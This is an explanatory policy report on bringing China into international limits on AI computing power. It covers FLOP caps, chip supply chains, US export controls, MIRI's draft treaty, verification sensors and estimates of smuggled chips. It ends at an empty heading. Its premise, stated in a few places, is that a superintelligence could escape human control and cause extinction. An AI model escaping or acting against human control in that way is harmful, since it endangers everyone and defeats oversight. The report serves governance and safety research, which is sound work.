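# China's Participation in Plans to Limit AI Computing Power

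## Why limits on AI computing power depend on China

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think that whoever builds it first may lose control of it, which could lead to human extinction. Since 2023, they have drafted plans to stop companies and governments from racing to build it. Many of these plans would limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A compute regime is an international arrangement that limits, tracks or licenses AI chips or their use. It has to be effective everywhere someone could build advanced AI, and China is the most important such place outside the United States.

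### Compute, FLOP and chips

To train an AI model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A training cap limits that total. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early cap, set at 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about four times as much, according to figures in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

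An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 80 years to reach Miotti's cap, and a thousand would take about a month. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert any stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. A hundred chips half as fast as an H100 count as 50. The conversion is less reliable for a national stock of mixed chips, because the ratio between two chips depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a FLOP, since Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, while developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer.

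AI chips are easier to regulate than AI software. A trained model is a file, and Chinese companies often publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, warned that tracing the descendants of such a model is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make chips a good target for regulation. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, and an inspector can count chips and work out how much training they allow. Chips are also expensive. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million.

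Limits on computing power become less effective over time because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. Miotti's draft therefore provides for yearly reviews of the cap, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. The trend also makes it riskier to leave any country out, since chips outside a regime's control become more dangerous every year even if their owner never buys more.

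### Who holds the supply chain

A few firms make AI chips, and each does only part of the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, names three of them in its *Summary* of the draft by Scher and colleagues, who work there. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them by building the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC needs lithography machines to project the circuit patterns onto the wafer, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of stacked memory, to work at full speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. All these firms are based in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security. China has its own chip designers, above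 all Huawei with its Ascend series, and a fabricator, SMIC, which has to work without EUV machines.

The United States has used its position in this chain against China since 2022. Its instrument is export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or services abroad. The main events are these:

- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment to China.
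- 17 October 2023: the department extends the rules to the A800 and H800, cut-down chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.
- 2 December 2024: the department restricts exports of HBM to China and adds 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.
- 13 January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the "AI diffusion" rule, which would limit chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announces its withdrawal on 13 May.
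- April 2025: the government requires a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for China. In July Nvidia announces that the government will grant such licences.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- 13 January 2026: the Commerce Department begins to review H200 exports to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial.
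- 19 November 2026: a new rule requires licences for large-scale remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network, by Chinese companies, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What a halt without China would gain

The case for including China is that a superintelligence that escaped control could kill everyone, whichever country built it. A country that stops alone gains little but time, and how much depends on how far behind its nearest competitor is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how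 long it would take to get from today's best models to superintelligence, so the six months is an estimate of the lead the United States would give up, not of the time until disaster.

The problem is also political. MIRI acknowledges that states do not want to fall behind their rivals, and a US government that saw China catch up and then pull ahead would come under great pressure to resume AI development. Milder plans face the same difficulty, because a cap at any level binds only those who accept it, and the advantage of ignoring it grows as more competitors comply.

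The six-month estimate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, six months older, in overall capabilities and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, four months older, in cyberattack skills. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months, compared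 with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

Some observers think America's lead has already gone. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one comparison of front-end coding (building what a user sees on a web page). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as a challenge to the usual estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

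Two models can score within 3% of each other and still be six months apart, because every good model scores near the top on tests that have become easy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, a private test written by CAISI in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. These estimates are for open models, not Chinese models specifically, though the best open models now come from China.

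Government testing reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted this as a lag of closer to six months in cyber capabilities, whereas Moonshot had claimed rough parity.

This evidence suggests that Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in late 2026, with the gap in cyber capabilities towards the short end. In November the House Homeland Security Committee declared that China's models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example was Z.ai's newest model, which an American developer had found able to build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous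 for general release five months earlier. The United States still has a lead, but it is alarming that such a capability went from a restricted American model to a free Chinese download in five months.

These figures all measure how quickly Chinese companies catch up with American ones, which is easier than leading. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. The China analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips and less capital, and that start-ups are especially constrained. If American developers stopped, their Chinese rivals might reach the old frontier in about half a year and then slow down, because they would have no more capable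 models to learn from. A US-only pause could therefore delay AI progress by somewhat more than six months. That is still far short of the halt Scher and colleagues want, which may have to last for decades.

### Four routes and five assumptions

The plans offer four ways of bringing China in. Under a verified deal, the United States and China would both accept limits and check each other's compliance, as in MIRI's draft agreement. A coalition of chip-supplying states would sell chips only to countries that accept the limits. The United States could also use its export controls as leverage, offering to relax them if China accepts limits or threatening to tighten them if it doesn't. The fourth way is coercion, which would use threats of sabotage or military force to keep China from building superintelligence. A plan can combine these approaches. MIRI's adds export controls on states that don't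 join and allows force as a last resort.

Between them the routes rest on five assumptions:

1. China shares the fear. Its leaders must come to think superintelligence so dangerous that they would give up the chance to have it first. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and they expect a better understanding of the risk to change that.
2. China accepts the terms. A government may fear superintelligence and still refuse a limit that would keep it permanently behind the United States.
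3. Others can count China's chips. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding some, which is why they reject a system of voluntary declarations and want the authorities to track down existing chips.
4. China stays dependent on foreign chips. An offer to sell them, or a threat to withhold them, loses its force once Chinese factories can meet the country's needs.
5. Other states follow. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China together could attract nearly every other country, by persuasion and benefits where possible and by sanctions where necessary.

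The routes depend on the five to different degrees. A verified deal could still work if China became self-sufficient in chips, provided that inspectors could monitor Chinese factories, but not if they failed to count the chips those factories had already made. The supplier coalition and export leverage could begin without any shared fear, since China might accept limits simply to get chips, but these routes are the most vulnerable to Huawei's progress. Coercion depends least on Chinese opinion, but anyone threatening a secret data centre would first have to find it.

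## A verified deal between the United States and China

The most detailed plan for a verified deal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with notes on precedents from earlier arms control. The United States and China would sign first, and Scher and colleagues expect other countries to follow.

### What China would sign

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. It would decide by consensus, so both governments would have to agree. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would employ the specialists who track chips, check what the chips are doing and review research. Its Director-General could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty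 days without the Council's approval. Either government could also veto the technical body's decisions. On paper, China would have as much power as the United States, which is a better position than it has under export controls, which Washington writes alone.

The deal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either inspector could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. Existing models would have a separate rule, because between 50 and 100 of them had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

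Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. This threshold also fits the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so an owner under the threshold could do small training runs freely, but an illegal one would be impractically slow. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and hand over a register of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. That deadline is optimistic, since the timetable in the paper's appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

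Some of the terms would matter more to China than to the United States. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, which would give China access to foreign chips and reverse most of American chip policy since 2022. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking China from buying EUV machines. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so China might have to stop trying to replace foreign chips with its own.

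Miotti's 2023 treaty draft is an earlier and much less detailed proposal. It has the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP, but leaves most of the details of how it would work for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith about inspections and an agency to enforce the treaty. The treaty would take effect once any two states ratified it, so it could begin without China. States would report suspected development of dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have vetoes. A member could leave on six months' notice and keep its chips.

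### Who can block an inspection

If one government suspected the other of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Once the Council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year.

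The accused government could block all of this, because a Council of two members that decides by consensus cannot act without its agreement. As host, it must also approve the individual inspectors, so it could obstruct an inspection by rejecting them. If the inspectors did find something, the Council would have to determine that there had been a violation before it could call for sanctions, and the accused government could presumably block that too.

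These inspections are modelled on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention is stricter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that its members can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, although none has ever done so. The paper suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for secret AI research. This would remove the veto over individual searches while giving each government some say over who approves them. A simpler fix would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both Council members objected.

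The veto does less harm to the rule on large training runs. A run above 10²² FLOP cannot start until both inspectors approve it, so it doesn't happen if the two governments disagree. If they disagree about a challenge inspection, nobody inspects the building. The veto also weakens the rule for chips that inspectors cannot monitor reliably. The technical body could order the owner to switch them off, but the owner's government could veto the order if it sat on the Council.

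There is still a good argument for the veto. Neither government is likely to sign an agreement that lets a foreign majority send inspectors into its military bases. Most of the assurance would also come from continuous monitoring at declared sites and from each country's own spies and satellites, rather than from challenge inspections. The draft commits the United States and China to independent verification efforts, gives both of them everything the technical body learns, and forbids either from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

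A refusal to cooperate would also be informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation. The MIRI draft would be stronger with such a rule. Without it, a government that faced a veto would have to act on its own. Article XII of the draft lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, with sabotage or force as the last resort.

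Leaving the agreement raises a similar problem. A government would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country or destroy them under supervision. The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes chips for phones and cars as well as AI. According to the paper, these conditions go beyond anything that could readily be found in earlier treaties.

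It is hard to imagine China or the United States complying. The one-year notice period is also very long compared with the breakout time, the time a country that leaves or cheats would need to complete a prohibited training run, so a government that had decided to race would have no reason to wait. By the paper's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the cap in a little over a day. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 could perform a hundred times as much training in under two weeks.

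Scher and colleagues recognise the danger, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. They left these out of the draft because they preferred to keep deterrence to a minimum. China would probably find a switch controlled by the United States harder to accept than any inspection.

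### Foreign inspectors and Chinese informers

There are many precedents for foreign inspectors. Under START I, a nuclear weapons treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after it took effect in 1994. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

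China never joined START I or the INF Treaty, so the best examples of rivals inspecting each other are stronger evidence of Moscow's willingness to be inspected than of Beijing's. INF inspectors also had to stay outside the buildings, whereas the draft AI agreement would give inspectors continuous access to the chips, many of them in commercial data centres. The most encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. By joining it, China accepted in principle that foreigners may inspect any site on its territory at short notice, although nobody has tested that promise.

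Beijing would find the whistleblower protections harder to accept. Under Article X, an employee, supplier or public official with credible information about a violation could report it to the coalition or directly to any member government. Members would have to void confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, refrain from punishing the person or their family, and offer asylum. If a Chinese official told the US government about a secret military data centre, China would be barred from punishing that official. The United States would have the same obligation towards an American official who informed Beijing.

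The precedents would not reassure China. A 1949 law let the Central Intelligence Agency bring up to a hundred defectors a year to the United States with their families, and a 1992 law offered visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues also considered cash rewards, but worry that countries would see these as paying citizens to betray them. China could sign the article and still deter its people from talking, since inspectors would have trouble proving that the state had punished someone for talking rather than for some other offence.

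Even so, a secret project would have to trust many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the workers who built and maintained the data centres. They suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a potential informer need not attract attention by seeking one out. A national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. However, a government could limit the project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and such projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

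Counting chips can't enforce the draft's restrictions on research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft would monitor. To detect such work, the governments would have to interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk companies and rely on informers. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but few Chinese researchers would reveal a secret state project in front of a Chinese official.

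### What each side would learn

The agreement would reveal much about each country's computing power even if both complied. The United States would learn from China's register where China's large clusters are, how many Huawei chips they contain, and how many Nvidia chips had arrived despite export controls. It would have to be just as open about its own clusters. Each country could also use the other's register to choose military targets. The paper acknowledges that putting chips in fewer places makes them easier to disable, but counts this as an advantage because it would deter cheating. The Chinese military might see it as a drawback.

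Companies would also risk losing secrets. The technical body could examine all the code and data for each training run above 10²² FLOP, though only under supervision, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. It could also ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished one. Article XIII bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Yet Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The negotiators would have to decide which rule applies to the models themselves, or the inspectors could end up passing an American company's model to Beijing.

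Baker and colleagues describe ways to reduce these leaks. The host country's staff can accompany inspectors everywhere, as they have done in nuclear arms control for decades. Both countries can use identical monitoring devices with published designs and take apart a random sample to check for hidden transmitters. The computers that analyse the readings can sit in a sealed facility that releases only a fixed amount of information, perhaps just a yes or no. These measures are slow and expensive, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that securing the devices would be challenging.

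The draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence sites, with less physical access for foreigners and more automated monitoring. Neither government would be likely to sign without this exception. But a government would be most likely to put a secret superintelligence project at a military site, and automated monitoring is the least mature part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could seem unfair, but the risk that one side uses the exception to cheat seems more serious.

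### Which checks work now

Inspectors at a declared site mainly have to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do other work), because the draft would ban large-scale training but allow inference on existing models. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but most are unfinished. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspections could begin immediately but that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. The table combines their ratings with those of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues.

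| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | People count the chips and make sure none leave | Usable now |
| Shutdown | Inspectors confirm that the chips are off | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | People reveal violations, on purpose or by accident | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The links can carry a model's answers but not the much heavier traffic of training | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
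| Network taps and power sensors | Devices outside the chips record their data traffic or electricity use | Open to cheating until research advances |
| Rerunning declared work | Trusted computers repeat parts of a job to see if the results match | Needs computers that both countries trust |
| Security features inside chips | The chips record or restrict their own activity | Two to five years of development |

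The last estimate comes from a 2024 study of secure chips. When Scher and colleagues used it more than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and saw no reason to shorten it.

The sensors still need much improvement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether power readings could separate training from inference. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The study tested three detection rules on five decoy workloads that imitated this rhythm without training anything, and every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed around half the recordings of asynchronous training, in which chips don't all wait for one another. False alarms could lead to repeated disputes between Washington and Beijing, but missed training is worse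 because it could let either government break the deal undetected.

Other groups are working on different sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, which is far easier than monitoring a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device to tap a cluster's data traffic and record it in a way both countries could trust. Even if such devices worked, the countries would have to make and install many of them. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

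The remaining option is inspection by people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft tries to address these limits by stationing inspectors at the sites and adding tamper-proof cameras. Where that isn't enough, the draft requires the chips to stay off until better methods are available.

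*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that governments could prevent violations at declared sites, because in the worst case they could cut the power to the whole facility. This fallback makes the technical case for a deal stronger than the state of the sensors suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less computing. They assessed only technical feasibility, not objections based on sovereignty, which are likely to be China's main ones. If the agreement began tomorrow, China would have to either admit foreign inspectors permanently to each large data centre or switch it off. The United States would face the same choice with many more chips, so it might well be the first to object.

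### From hotlines to limits

Scher and colleagues do not expect either government to sign soon. They say the political will does not exist, and they list what the United States would give up, including its technological lead and perhaps some of its secrets. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should change leaders' minds once they understand it. MIRI adds that many policies lack political support until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could persuade governments quickly. This is a reasonable argument for having a draft ready, but it gives little reason to think that a frightened Chinese government would choose this agreement over, say, racing harder to build the first superintelligence itself.

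The paper also describes a gradual path in four stages. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Each government would begin to track its own chips and fund research on verification. The second stage would add secure hotlines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them, and advance notice of major training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only in the third stage, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth.

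The early steps are useful in themselves and would require few concessions from China. A hotline requires no inspectors, and a confidential report can leave out model weights and algorithms. The third stage is harder because the two governments would have to let each other check their data centres. Answering the hotline reliably would be only modest evidence that they were ready for that. Joint tests at one or two civilian sites in each country would be better evidence, and would also show whether the sensors work when people try to fool them.

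Scher and colleagues accept that going slowly would make the agreement harder to verify. Algorithms would keep improving, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. There would also be more chips to find and more capable models already in circulation. Once existing models can do dangerous AI research by themselves, inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible. They designed the agreement for the technology of 2025 and warned that it might not be sufficient if governments waited.

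## Counting the AI chips China already has

A verified deal would begin with a baseline inventory, an agreed count of the AI chips each country holds when the regime starts, because inspectors can only monitor chips they know about. The count matters even more for a stock freeze, which holds each country's total at its level on a given date, because a chip left out of the count stays outside the limit for as long as it works.

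Accountants check a warehouse by comparing what is on the shelves with what came in and what went out. The same identity applies to a country's chips:

declared chips = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output − failed chips − re-exports

If China declared far fewer chips than the right-hand side, it would have to explain the difference. But American officials have good records only for legal imports. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, is a detailed public attempt to estimate the other terms.

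| Term | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Court cases, journalism and a simulation |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and rated chip speeds |
| Failed chips | No estimate | | |
| Re-exports | No estimate | | |
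| Total in China | About 1.8 million | | |

The total leaves out about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because those chips would count toward the host countries' inventories. Including them brings ChinaTalk's estimate to 2.8 million. A companion article estimated the number from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging because the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. But ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude, which is far too imprecise for a treaty.

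### Imports, Chinese chips and scrap

Legal imports are the easiest part to count because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the October 2022 controls, then about 240,000 A800s and H800s, then almost 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing capacity, because each has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200. But the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. An inventory in H100-equivalents would therefore be a better measure of how much training China can do than of how many users or AI agents it can serve.

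Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for more than three quarters of the domestic part of the count, and chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers make up the rest. The main difficulty is converting Ascends into H100-equivalents, since their real performance may fall short of their rated performance. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This makes the inventory harder to check from outside, because American authorities can obtain Nvidia's sales records by subpoena but not Huawei's. Some of the smaller Chinese designers plan to go public, and their prospectuses should include more information about shipments.

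Converting a total for computing power into a number of chips depends on the precision of the operations counted. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If the comment is accurate and the speaker meant 16-bit operations, this is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's total. If the speaker meant 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it is only about 800,000.

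If inspectors find fewer chips than expected, China's easiest explanation may be that the missing ones failed. Scher and colleagues anticipate this in Article V of their draft agreement, which counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The rule doesn't cover chips that owners scrapped before the agreement began. If China claimed to have thrown away 5% of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to accept or reject the loss of 90,000 with little evidence either way. Claims that chips were re-exported should be easier to check, because the foreign buyer ought to have them.

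### Estimates of smuggling

The number of smuggled chips is the most uncertain part of the count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to deny that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. On 1 December 2026, he agreed under oath to House investigators that some had gone there, according to a congressman's statement that Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Two days later, Huang told senators that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

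Two cases dominate the public evidence. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. A brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, FDD (2026), dates the alleged sales to 2024 and 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang has said that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, as far as Huang knows.

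Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the Supermicro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the missing Megaspeed chips at about 111,000. Together they account for almost 90% of the diverted or missing chips in its list of cases from 2024 and 2025. The documented total would therefore change sharply if the allegations in either case proved wrong or if investigators found another scheme of the same size.

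Researchers have to estimate what the cases leave out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced an early figure by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each might sell in a year. CNAS (2025) also describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk took the CNAS estimate for 2024 and added a simulation for 2025. The Supermicro indictment raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

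Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from known cases of diversion, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled them up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that the public record covered between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about 25%, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second used CNAS's resale approach, with 20 to 200 sellers in 2025, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a broker. Its median was 700,000. Averaging the results of many random draws from both estimates gave 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

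| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | To late 2025 | None | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk and the resale half of Epoch AI's model both built on CNAS's work. The 25% detection rate is also a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than smuggling.

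Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors may already know about some of them. Surprisingly, the higher figure comes from Chinese customs. If its records are this accurate, they could be one of the best sources for a baseline inventory.

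Other public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a report from a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.5% of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

The newest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). An H100 uses 700 watts. If half of the 1.5 gigawatts went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about a million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

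For a negotiator, the width of these ranges matters more than the medians. ChinaTalk's estimates of legally acquired and domestically made chips add up to almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.65 million, and adding its highest brings it to about 3 million. China could declare the lower total, hide more than a million H100-equivalents, and still be consistent with published estimates. American intelligence agencies may know more, but to challenge a declaration they would have to be willing to show their evidence.

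An honest Chinese government would also have trouble counting the chips, because it may not know where all the smuggled ones are. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so their owners have little to fear from Beijing, but they might hide the chips to protect their suppliers. The draft register would include serial numbers where available, and American prosecutors could use these to find out who had diverted each chip. The agreement would probably need an amnesty, with a promise that the United States would neither seize smuggled chips nor use the register in court. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity in monitored data centres.

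### A 1% undercount

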